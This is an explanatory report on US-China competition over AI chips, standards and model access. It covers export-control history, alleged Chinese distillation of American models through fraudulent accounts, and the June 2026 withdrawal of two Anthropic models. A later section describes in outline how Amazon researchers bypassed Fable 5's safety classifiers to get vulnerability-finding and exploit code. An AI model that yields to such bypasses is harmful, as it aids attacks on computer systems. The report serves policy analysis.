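# US-China Competition over AI Standards and Platforms, and Restrictions on Advanced AI Models

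## What access controls, technical standards and decoupling mean

The United States and China are home to nearly all the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Sovereign by necessity*, a University of Surrey study (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), puts the two countries' share of the computing power behind frontier AI at about 90 per cent. All fifty of the top-ranked models come from one or the other. Each government wants the rest of the world to build on its own country's chips, models and technical rules, and each has begun to limit who may have them. An access control is a rule, imposed by a government or a company, about who may use a model or obtain its weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who holds them can run the model.

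Rivalry between the United States and China is only one possible reason for restricting an AI model. A government may fear that a rival state will gain from the model, or that the model will help a criminal break into a hospital's computers. The second fear would exist even if the two countries were close allies. Officials' stated reasons are some evidence of motive, but who a rule applies to is usually better evidence, because a rule against one country suggests a different worry from a rule against all foreigners.

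Restrictions may also lead to platform decoupling, in which AI technology splits into two separate sets whose products no longer depend on each other or work together, perhaps with rival technical standards as well. A country that loses access to American chips or models, or expects to, can buy Chinese ones or build its own, and decoupling results if enough buyers do so. It is hard to separate the effects of a restriction from changes that were already under way, since a country with ambitions in AI may build its own chips whether or not anyone stops selling to it.

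### The layers of an AI service and where a state can cut them

Engineers call the layers that an AI service needs an AI stack. Chips do the calculations. Data centres house large numbers of chips, and chip software lets programmers run code on them. The model and the applications that people see sit on top of these layers. Technical rules connect the layers and let programs exchange data. A bank in Jakarta whose chatbot answers customers relies on every layer, though it may have a contract with only one company and not know whose chips the service uses.

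Chips are the easiest layer for a state to control, because they are physical objects that few companies can make. But a company that cannot buy chips can rent time on them in a foreign data centre. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), an analysis of US rules by the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes Chinese companies turning to foreign data centres and cloud services after Washington restricted chip sales. To close that route, a government has to regulate cloud computing too. Weights are also hard to control, because they are files that a thief or a careless employee can send anywhere in seconds. *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*, by the law firm Steptoe, groups chips, rented computing and weights as the "AI access triad".

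That list leaves out access over the internet, which is how most people use AI. The user sends a request, the developer's computers run the model, and an answer comes back, so the user never holds the weights. A model that its developer offers only on these terms is a closed model. Because every answer is computed on machines the developer controls, the developer can withdraw the model by ceasing to run it. A government with legal power over the developer can order it to do so, without having to find or seize any copies. Buying through an intermediary does not protect customers from a withdrawal. When a US order led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, customers who reached them through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same moment because, as Woodward and Rogoyski explain, the legal duty fell on the supplier of the model.

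An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Once a ministry in another country has downloaded them, it can run the model on its own machines without contacting the developer. The developer's government can still close the download site and forbid companies within its jurisdiction to use the model, but it cannot reach the ministry's copy. US officials faced the same problem in the 1990s, when they classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Knowledge of encryption spread through academic papers and free software, and by 2000 the US government had removed most of the controls.

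This protection covers only the version already on the disk. A developer can keep its next model closed, and the old copy will fall behind. Large models also need many good chips. Kimi K3, for example, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). A country can therefore hold a model that no one can take away and still depend on a foreign government for the hardware to run it. For this reason, Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep lawful copies of weights and the capacity to run them, and not to count on a download site staying open.

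### Formal standards, de facto standards and lock-in

A formal standard is a technical specification that a recognised standards body has adopted. *Small Yards, Big Tents* (Kerry, 2024), a Brookings Institution report, lists the main international bodies for AI standards: the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the International Telecommunication Union and the standards arm of the engineers' association IEEE. A joint committee of ISO and IEC had issued 17 AI standards and reports by March 2024 and was working on 27 more. Experts, mostly from industry, draft the texts and try to reach consensus. Nobody has to follow a standard unless a government writes it into law, although the World Trade Organization encourages its members to adopt international standards because differing national ones can act as barriers to trade.

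A de facto standard is a technology that becomes the common way of doing something because most people use it, whether or not a committee has approved it. A formal standard can also become a de facto one, and Kerry notes that the main test of a formal standard's quality is whether the market adopts it. But a committee may agree on a specification that no company implements, while one supplier's proprietary format comes into general use.

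The United States, the European Union and China handle formal standards differently. American companies lead the work under a private umbrella body, with a government agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, as convenor. The European Commission can request standards that override those of member states. In China, ministries organise the companies that draft standards, under the direction of the state and the Communist Party. Kerry finds that the American and European strategies are partly a reaction to China's growing role, above all in mobile networks, and thinks the alarm is overdone. Participants said that Chinese delegates were often constructive, and that attempts to game the process mostly failed because other experts weeded out weak proposals. These impressions predate the model restrictions of 2026, but they count against the assumption that political rivalry must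 produce rival formal standards. De facto standards do not go through this expert review and are decided by the number of customers.

Suppose an insurance company pays supplier A 100,000 dollars a year to use a model, and its staff have written forty small programs that send requests in A's format. Supplier B offers an equally good model for 70,000 dollars a year but does not accept that format, and rewriting and testing the programs would cost 120,000 dollars. Over three years, switching would save the company 90,000 dollars in fees, less than the cost of the move, so it stays with A. This is called lock-in, and the 120,000 dollars is the switching cost. If both suppliers accepted a common format and the move cost only 20,000 dollars, the company would earn that back within the first year. Add-on software strengthens lock-in, because its makers write for A, where most customers are, and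 each new add-on gives the next customer another reason to choose A.

Now suppose that A's government might order A to cut the company off, that B's government would not, and that a sudden stop would cost the company 400,000 dollars. Without this risk, moving to B would lose the company 30,000 dollars over three years, or 10,000 a year. A 2.5 per cent yearly chance of losing 400,000 dollars is also an expected loss of 10,000 a year, so moving makes financial sense at any higher risk. Once the company has rewritten its programs for B, it will not return to A even if the threat ends, because switching back would also cost money and A still charges more. A brief restriction can therefore have a lasting effect. But the result depends heavily on the switching cost. If that were 500,000 dollars instead of 120,000, the yearly risk would have to exceed 34 per cent before the company moved, and most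 customers would stay.

### Hubs, chokepoints and the reason to leave

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that real networks tend to grow lopsided, contrary to a common liberal view that globalisation spreads power across many loosely connected centres through trade and communication. Newcomers gain most by linking to the member that already has the most links, and private companies often centralise networks simply because hubs make complexity easier to manage. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or deny an adversary the use of the network (the "chokepoint effect").

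Their cases were the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to send each other payment instructions. They chose cases that differed in how far US jurisdiction reached and in whether the United States had suitable domestic institutions, because a state gains little from a hub on its territory if it lacks the legal means to direct it. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the general idea in terms of bargaining, where a well-placed member of a network can use its position to get better terms from the others.

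This account fits AI imperfectly. Woodward and Rogoyski, who apply it to frontier models, point out that the hub in AI is a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure that serves them, whereas SWIFT is a true network. The difference matters more than they allow. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, but a model answers a question equally well if nobody else uses it. Frontier models are concentrated in two countries mostly because they cost so much to make. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of hardware and energy for a leading model's final training run has grown about 2.4 times each year since 2016, and that a single run for a large model will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Network effects are stronger in the layers around the model, in chip software and the rules by which programs connect.

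Using a chokepoint can drive customers away, because it works only on those who depend on it and each use shows others the risks of dependence. Woodward and Rogoyski write that "coercion invites exit, and repeated coercion accelerates it." Their best evidence is satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, China and Russia together spent tens of billions of dollars on systems of their own (Galileo, BeiDou and a restored GLONASS). The possibility of denial was enough to make even allies build an alternative, since no American promise could be wholly credible.

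The comparison has a weak point. Several rich governments and blocs paid for their own satellites, but Woodward and Rogoyski themselves conclude that no state outside the United States and China is on a credible path to building frontier models independently. So a third country that wants to leave the American hub must go to the Chinese one or accept something less capable. Partial exits can also be illusory. A national data centre frees its owner from American cloud companies but usually leaves it dependent on another layer of American technology. Woodward and Rogoyski take the scramble for alternatives after June 2026 as confirmation of the theory, but customers can look for another supplier without switching. Confirming the theory would require evidence that customers moved despite the switching costs.

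### US export control law from 2018 to 2025

Export controls are Washington's main legal tool for closing such chokepoints. They require a government licence before a technology goes to a foreign country or person. The basic statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the president standing authority, with no expiry date, over dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications. Its predecessor lapsed in 2001, and for most of the years around that date presidents kept the controls in force under emergency powers.

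The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) explains how they work. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with a code and a reason for control. An exporter looks up the code and the destination to see whether it needs a licence. Nearly all American products fall under the regulations even if they are not on the list, so BIS can also require a licence because of who the buyer is or what the buyer intends to do. Showing certain technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a "deemed export". A criminal violation can bring a fine of up to a million dollars and up to twenty years in prison. If a foreign supplier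 readily offers an equivalent product in sufficient quantity, BIS may in some cases reverse its refusal of a licence.

On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used export controls to restrict Chinese AI. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (BIS, 2022) announced licence requirements for advanced chips, for anything bound for a Chinese supercomputer, and for equipment going to Chinese plants that made chips above certain technical thresholds. Licence applications for Chinese-owned plants faced a "presumption of denial", while those for multinationals' plants in China would be reviewed case by case. BIS also required licences for Americans who helped such plants, and extended its controls to some chips that foreign companies made abroad. Gibson Dunn describes the aim as control of four chokepoints: the chips,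 the machines that make them, the parts of those machines, and the design software.

In this case, rivalry clearly led to restriction. BIS singled out China and cited its weapons programmes, military decision-making and surveillance of citizens as the reasons. One official added that China "seeks to become a world leader in artificial intelligence by 2030". That remark also shows that China was already spending heavily on its own computing before the controls began, which complicates any later claim about decoupling.

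BIS went much further in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for favoured destinations. It also brought model weights under export control for the first time. A new category on the control list, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Steptoe estimated the cost of that much computing at about 70 million dollars.

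BIS sorted the world into three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Chips | Closed weights in category 4E091 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 allies, among them Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted | Generally free to obtain |
| Middle | Most of the world | Limited quantities; more for approved data centres | Licence normally refused, but top-tier companies could keep weights there under security conditions |
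| Bottom | China, Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes | Existing near-total restrictions stayed | No supply |

The middle tier had some surprising members, including Israel, Poland, Portugal, Singapore, Switzerland and India (Bean, *Trump's Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions*). An approved company from the top tier could place no more than 7 per cent of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. BIS set limits for approved local companies that would keep their chip clusters about twelve months behind the size it expected the most advanced models to need.

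The motives for the 2025 controls were more mixed than in 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warned that AI could help people without expertise to make chemical or biological weapons, a danger not specific to China. Yet BIS exempted all published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, and it did not restrict use over the internet. An amateur seeking to make such weapons could therefore have kept using the same models as before. BIS instead restricted possession of the best weights and the capacity to train their successors, which matter chiefly to states and large companies. This design suits a contest between states better than it suits preventing misuse by individuals, though the exemptions may have other explanations, since controlling files that anyone can already download would achieve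 little.

The rule also made decoupling a condition of access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) required data centre operators seeking approved status to show that they no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies, and to meet US government specifications for computer security. Gibson Dunn expected middle-tier countries to align with US technology over time and to adopt American computing standards along with the chips. The export control could thus have spread American standards, with access to chips as the inducement.

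The Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cites the burden on American companies and the diplomatic harm of "downgrading" dozens of countries to second-tier status. Steptoe reports that critics had made a related argument, that limits on the middle tier would push undecided countries towards other partners. This is the exit argument again, and it remained a prediction because the main limits never took effect.

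On the same day, BIS warned companies about the risks of using Chinese chips, naming Huawei's Ascend line, and of letting American chips be used to train Chinese models. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* notes that the earlier chip controls stayed in force. BIS promised to replace the Diffusion Rule, but according to Woodward and Rogoyski, the administration had not put a successor framework in place by August 2026. The Commerce Department still had all the authority it needed under the 2018 act and its regulations, and in June 2026 it used that authority to restrict access to a running model, which the Diffusion Rule had not covered.

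## The dispute over Chinese laboratories learning from US models

American companies began closing their models to Chinese users two years before the June 2026 order. In June 2024 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, told software developers in China that from 9 July it would block their access to its application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' programs send requests to its models. *US’ OpenAI to Block Access to Its AI Tools in China* (Shi, 2024) reported that the block applied everywhere outside a list of 188 supported countries and regions, which did not include mainland China, Hong Kong or Macao. OpenAI did not officially serve China even before this, but many developers there used its models anyway.

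When OpenAI warned that it would block access to its tools from China, it gave no reason beyond enforcing its existing policy. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024), it was unclear what had prompted the decision. OpenAI had recently shut down at least five covert influence operations, and Washington was pressing to limit China's access to advanced AI. Either concern could have prompted it. Chinese competitors Alibaba and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.AI) responded by posting notices urging developers to switch to their models.

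Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further in September 2025. It already refused to sell in China, but Chinese companies were buying through subsidiaries in other countries. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organisation controlled from an unsupported region through its ownership, wherever it operates. Majority ownership is enough, even if it runs through a chain of companies. The ban therefore covers a Singapore firm owned by a Hong Kong holding company with a Beijing parent, but not one with a 20 per cent Chinese shareholder, unless the ownership structure gives that shareholder control in some other way. A commentator quoted by TRT World called this the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major American AI company.

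Anthropic was also much more open about its motives. It argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, so a subsidiary's products might serve the Chinese military. It added that such companies could use distillation to improve their own models and compete with American and allied firms. Anthropic has an obvious financial interest in the second reason. China is not the only unsupported region, but a rule about corporate ownership mainly affects large companies and hardly affects lone criminals. This suggests that Anthropic was more concerned about rivalry than about misuse by individuals.

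### What distillation transfers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. A developer gives the stronger model (the "teacher") many tasks, such as programming problems, and trains its own model (the "student") to imitate the answers. Answers that include the intermediate reasoning are especially useful. The teacher can also score the student's own attempts, and the developer then trains the student to score higher. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

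The student's developer does not get the teacher's weights, training data or software. It still needs chips and a student model that already handles language and code, which takes an earlier and much larger stage of training on general text. Distillation saves work mainly in the later stage, when a developer turns the raw model into one that can plan a task, use tools and correct its own mistakes. Good examples for that stage are expensive to produce, and the teacher's developer has already paid for them.

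Ordinary use of a closed model became a strategic concern because a company can distil a model using only its answers. The Diffusion Rule had controlled model weights but not use over the internet. Since selling access means providing answers, the seller can do little beyond choosing its customers and looking for suspicious use.

Anthropic also warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as those against helping with biological weapons. This is plausible because a distilled model learns mostly what its developer chooses to ask the original about, though the developer can add its own restrictions. Anthropic says DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the low-cost R1 model, had Claude write "censorship-safe" answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

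### What the laboratories and Congress reported

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, counted in exchanges (a request and the model's reply). In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. It accused Alibaba in a 10 June letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, described in eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. In September it reported campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) gives the new figures for Alibaba, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* gives those for Moonshot.

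| Company accused | Anthropic's disclosure | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 across DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | See DeepSeek |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | See DeepSeek |
| Alibaba | June 2026, for 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | About 25,000 |
| Alibaba | September 2026, for May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |
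| Moonshot | September 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their figures cannot be added together. In the February figures, MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three, for less than 1 per cent.

It is harder to judge how far to trust the attributions. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in them, based on technical records that in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. It watched MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and compared the timing with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. These claims are specific enough for the accused companies to try to rebut in detail. But Anthropic described the records without publishing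 them, and it sells a competing product and campaigns for export controls.

The Next Web reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the replies as coming from its own model, Kimi. This was not distillation in the strict sense, because forwarding a request does not by itself improve a model, though Moonshot could have saved the replies as training material. For Chinese readers, the news was partly about privacy. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) led with the claim that Chinese users' data had leaked to Anthropic's model. If Anthropic's claim is right, some people who chose a Chinese product were unknowingly using an American one, about a year after Anthropic had banned Chinese-owned companies.

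Other American developers made similar complaints, which the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party collected in an April 2026 report. OpenAI told the committee that most of the hostile distillation it saw appeared to come from China and some from Russia. It also said R1 showed "reasoning structures and phrase patterns" like those of its own models. Such similarities are weaker evidence than account records, because ChatGPT's writing is widespread online and a model can pick up its patterns there. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini model and said such attacks did not come only from China.

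The committee described this as "industrial-scale fraud" and recommended that the government treat it as industrial espionage. It wanted the Justice Department to consider prosecutions under economic espionage and computer fraud laws. It also wanted BIS to consider adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List with a presumption of denial, meaning that American suppliers would need a licence to serve them and applications would normally be refused. Zhipu had been on the list since January 2025.

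Yet the committee admitted that it used "steal" in a "broader strategic sense", and that existing law did not always clearly cover the conduct. It therefore asked Congress to define "adversarial distillation" as a controlled transfer of technology. Its proposed definition covers anyone who gets round a developer's access restrictions, uses false credentials, or breaks terms of service that forbid using a model's outputs to build a competitor. A breach of contract alone could then become an export control matter, and since AI companies write their own terms of service, they would partly decide what the government controls.

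The committee's report also describes vendors on a Chinese shopping site openly selling unauthorised access to American models despite the company bans. Claude seemed to be the most popular, and the top listings showed 50,000 transactions. Alibaba and Zhipu had hoped in 2024 to win over the customers OpenAI shut out, but many of these buyers evidently preferred an American model, even though they might lose access at any moment.

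### The accusation against Moonshot

In a White House memo the same month, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He promised that the government would share intelligence with the companies and help them coordinate their defences. The legal affairs site Lawfare was "underwhelmed" by these measures. In a cable reported by TechRadar, the State Department told diplomats to raise the subject with other governments. The cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

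Kratsios also doubted that distilled models would last. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports his view that companies which build on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in the results. If he is right, better defences at the American companies might be enough. But Anthropic was more pessimistic in its June letter to senators, which, according to Lawfare, said that Alibaba's campaign would bring China advanced cyber capabilities sooner, help the Chinese military, and turn "hundreds of billions of dollars" of American investment into a subsidy for competitors.

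On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it described as world-class on several benchmarks. Six days later Kratsios accused the company of targeting Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, through large-scale distillation, and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) noted that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had gone into Kimi K3. AI researchers disagreed about whether the release dates left enough time for distillation.

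The dates do not settle whether Moonshot learned from Fable 5. The short interval limits what it could have learned but does not rule it out, since MiniMax's switch within a day suggests that a company can start collecting a new model's answers almost at once, and a developer can add new examples late in training. Moonshot could also have learned from older Claude models, since Anthropic had attributed 3.4 million exchanges to it in February. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes only one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class. That is compatible with Kratsios's allegation, but a campaign against Fable 5 would not prove that Kimi K3 owed its abilities to that campaign.

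American officials then spoke of an investigation and possible sanctions. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which also runs the country's export controls, replied on 27 July with *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), Beijing's first direct response to the charge against Moonshot. MOFCOM said the accusation lacked evidence and legal backing. It argued that Chinese models trailed American ones too closely for copying to be the explanation, and that some already led the world. It also accused Washington of a double standard, because "many" American companies had distilled Chinese models for their own research and training. It threatened to take "all measures necessary" against any action that substantially harmed China's interests.

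The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown University centre that translated the statement, pointed out that MOFCOM denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while calling distillation a common practice in both countries. Both claims can be true, but the second makes the first less important. MOFCOM named no American company that had distilled a Chinese model. Even if many have, distilling Kimi K3, an open-weight model, differs from distilling the models of Anthropic, which refuses to serve Chinese companies at all and complains of fraudulent accounts. MOFCOM's legal argument is stronger, given what the House committee conceded.

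It also said that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. Sanctions on Moonshot might therefore hurt American companies that build on its work, which gives the US government a reason for caution whether or not the accusation is true.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint warning. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the agencies said that six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, since at least late 2024. CyberScoop reported that the agencies placed distillation at "the core" of these companies' development strategy. According to CyberInsider, the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity. The House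 committee had made a stronger allegation, calling the conduct "strategically directed". MOFCOM again said that the charges had no basis in fact or law.

In November BIS issued a rule requiring licences for foreign data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Neither the September warning nor the November rule was a sanction on Moonshot for distillation. The rule may still limit distillation, because a company needs chips to train on the answers it has collected. Anthropic had made that argument in February, concluding that distillation strengthened the case for chip controls.

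### How much of China's progress distillation explains

The House Select Committee on the CCP made the boldest claim. It wrote that China "could not field a competitive AI industry" without imported chipmaking equipment, American chips in foreign data centres, imported memory chips and stolen model capabilities. The committee grouped these four causes together and did not say how much distillation contributed. Much of its other evidence concerns chips, and it credited China with some of the best AI engineers in the world. Just Security, an online forum on law and security, concluded more modestly that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone", but it relied on the same disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it adds no independent support.

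The amount of data involved suggests that Chinese models are not mere copies of US ones. Developers use trillions of tokens in the first stage of training a large model, so most of what a Chinese model has learned must have come from sources other than the billions of tokens produced by US models. Distillation still matters, because in the later stage of training a fairly small set of good examples can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

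Chinese companies can also point to their own innovations. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. Z.AI says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large, though the comparison is its own. A developer cannot learn such a design from another model's answers, but a model with an original design may still have trained on Claude's outputs. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports the views of Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He says that distillation is a standard way of compressing models and that the Americans want to "kick away the ladder". Distillation is standard, but that does not show how far Alibaba depended on it, so his argument goes further than the evidence.

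Properly measuring the effect of US models' outputs on a Chinese model would require training the same model twice, with and without those outputs, and comparing the results. Only the Chinese developers could do this for their own models, and they have little reason to publish what they find. Outsiders can see requests arriving at Claude and, months later, a finished Chinese model, but they cannot see the training in between.

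The next best evidence is what happens when Chinese developers can get fewer answers from American models. Z.AI had planned to release a much larger model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but had not done so by the 26th. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that is right, distillation had been saving Z.AI time, and losing it slowed the company without stopping its work. However, this is one anonymous account of one model, and large projects often run late. The BIS rule came into force only on 19 November, so it can hardly explain a release that was already behind schedule. The rule will complicate later comparisons, because the same person expected it to push GLM-5.5 into 2027,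 and from then on Chinese developers will have been short of both American chips and answers from American models.

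## The US order of June 2026 that withdrew two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals everywhere from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial model already in wide public use, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

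### The voluntary order and the launch

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer could ask whether a model it was building counted as a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide using classified tests. If it did, the developer could let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before giving it to anyone else. The developer and the government would then choose "trusted partners", organisations that could use the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A rejected draft from May had allowed 90 days for the government's examination,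 while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Trump added that nothing in the section on frontier models authorised the government to require a licence to release one. Axios reported in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had pushed for that assurance because he thought licensing would favour the biggest laboratories. But another clause preserved every agency's existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power to license exports.

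Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that look for security holes to close them. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. It set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a dangerous request would get through only if it looked very innocent.

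Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent a total of thousands of hours trying to get around these safeguards. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once. Anthropic said at the time that people would probably find narrower ones.

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, found a bypass within two days. Its researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June. Officials then held several calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that the bypass was narrow.

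The two sides describe those calls differently. Sacks wrote that the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Senior officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company was given 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had not been told before then of a threat to national security. These accounts may all be partly right, since hours of argument about the flaw could have ended in a 90-minute ultimatum.

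Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on Friday afternoon. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times reprinted its report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom had helped build the models. Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as requests came in.

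### How Anthropic got the models back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the approved list included more than 100 American institutions, among them large companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable until 1 July, the day after he lifted the controls on both models.

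In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company describes what it did in the meantime. It trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, at the price of more false alarms during ordinary programming. It also made four commitments to the government:

- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, officials get early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them run tests.
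- Anthropic will quickly report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and will show the government its threat reports before publishing them.
- It will set up teams for joint research and give the government computing capacity for testing.
- It will work with officials and competitors towards a common, voluntary security standard for frontier models.

It is unclear whether Anthropic had to make these four commitments to get the order lifted. Anthropic says they build partly on nearly two years of earlier cooperation. Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentions a commitment to work on "protocols and standards and releases" but gives no details. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reported that it was unclear which changes had satisfied the Commerce Department, particularly on access by foreigners. None of the four published commitments requires Anthropic to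 check its users' nationality.

The government also kept some control over Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended. As of 30 June, Anthropic had restored the model only to the American organisations approved on 26 June, and it was still consulting officials about its other partners in the US and abroad.

### The legal mechanism

Companies normally learn from published rules whether they need an export licence. With an "is-informed" letter, BIS instead tells one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head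 of BIS, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review in this case (S&P Global, 2026).

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support for finding such a risk. But the regulation covers only a short list of countries, and Lutnick applied it to all foreigners.

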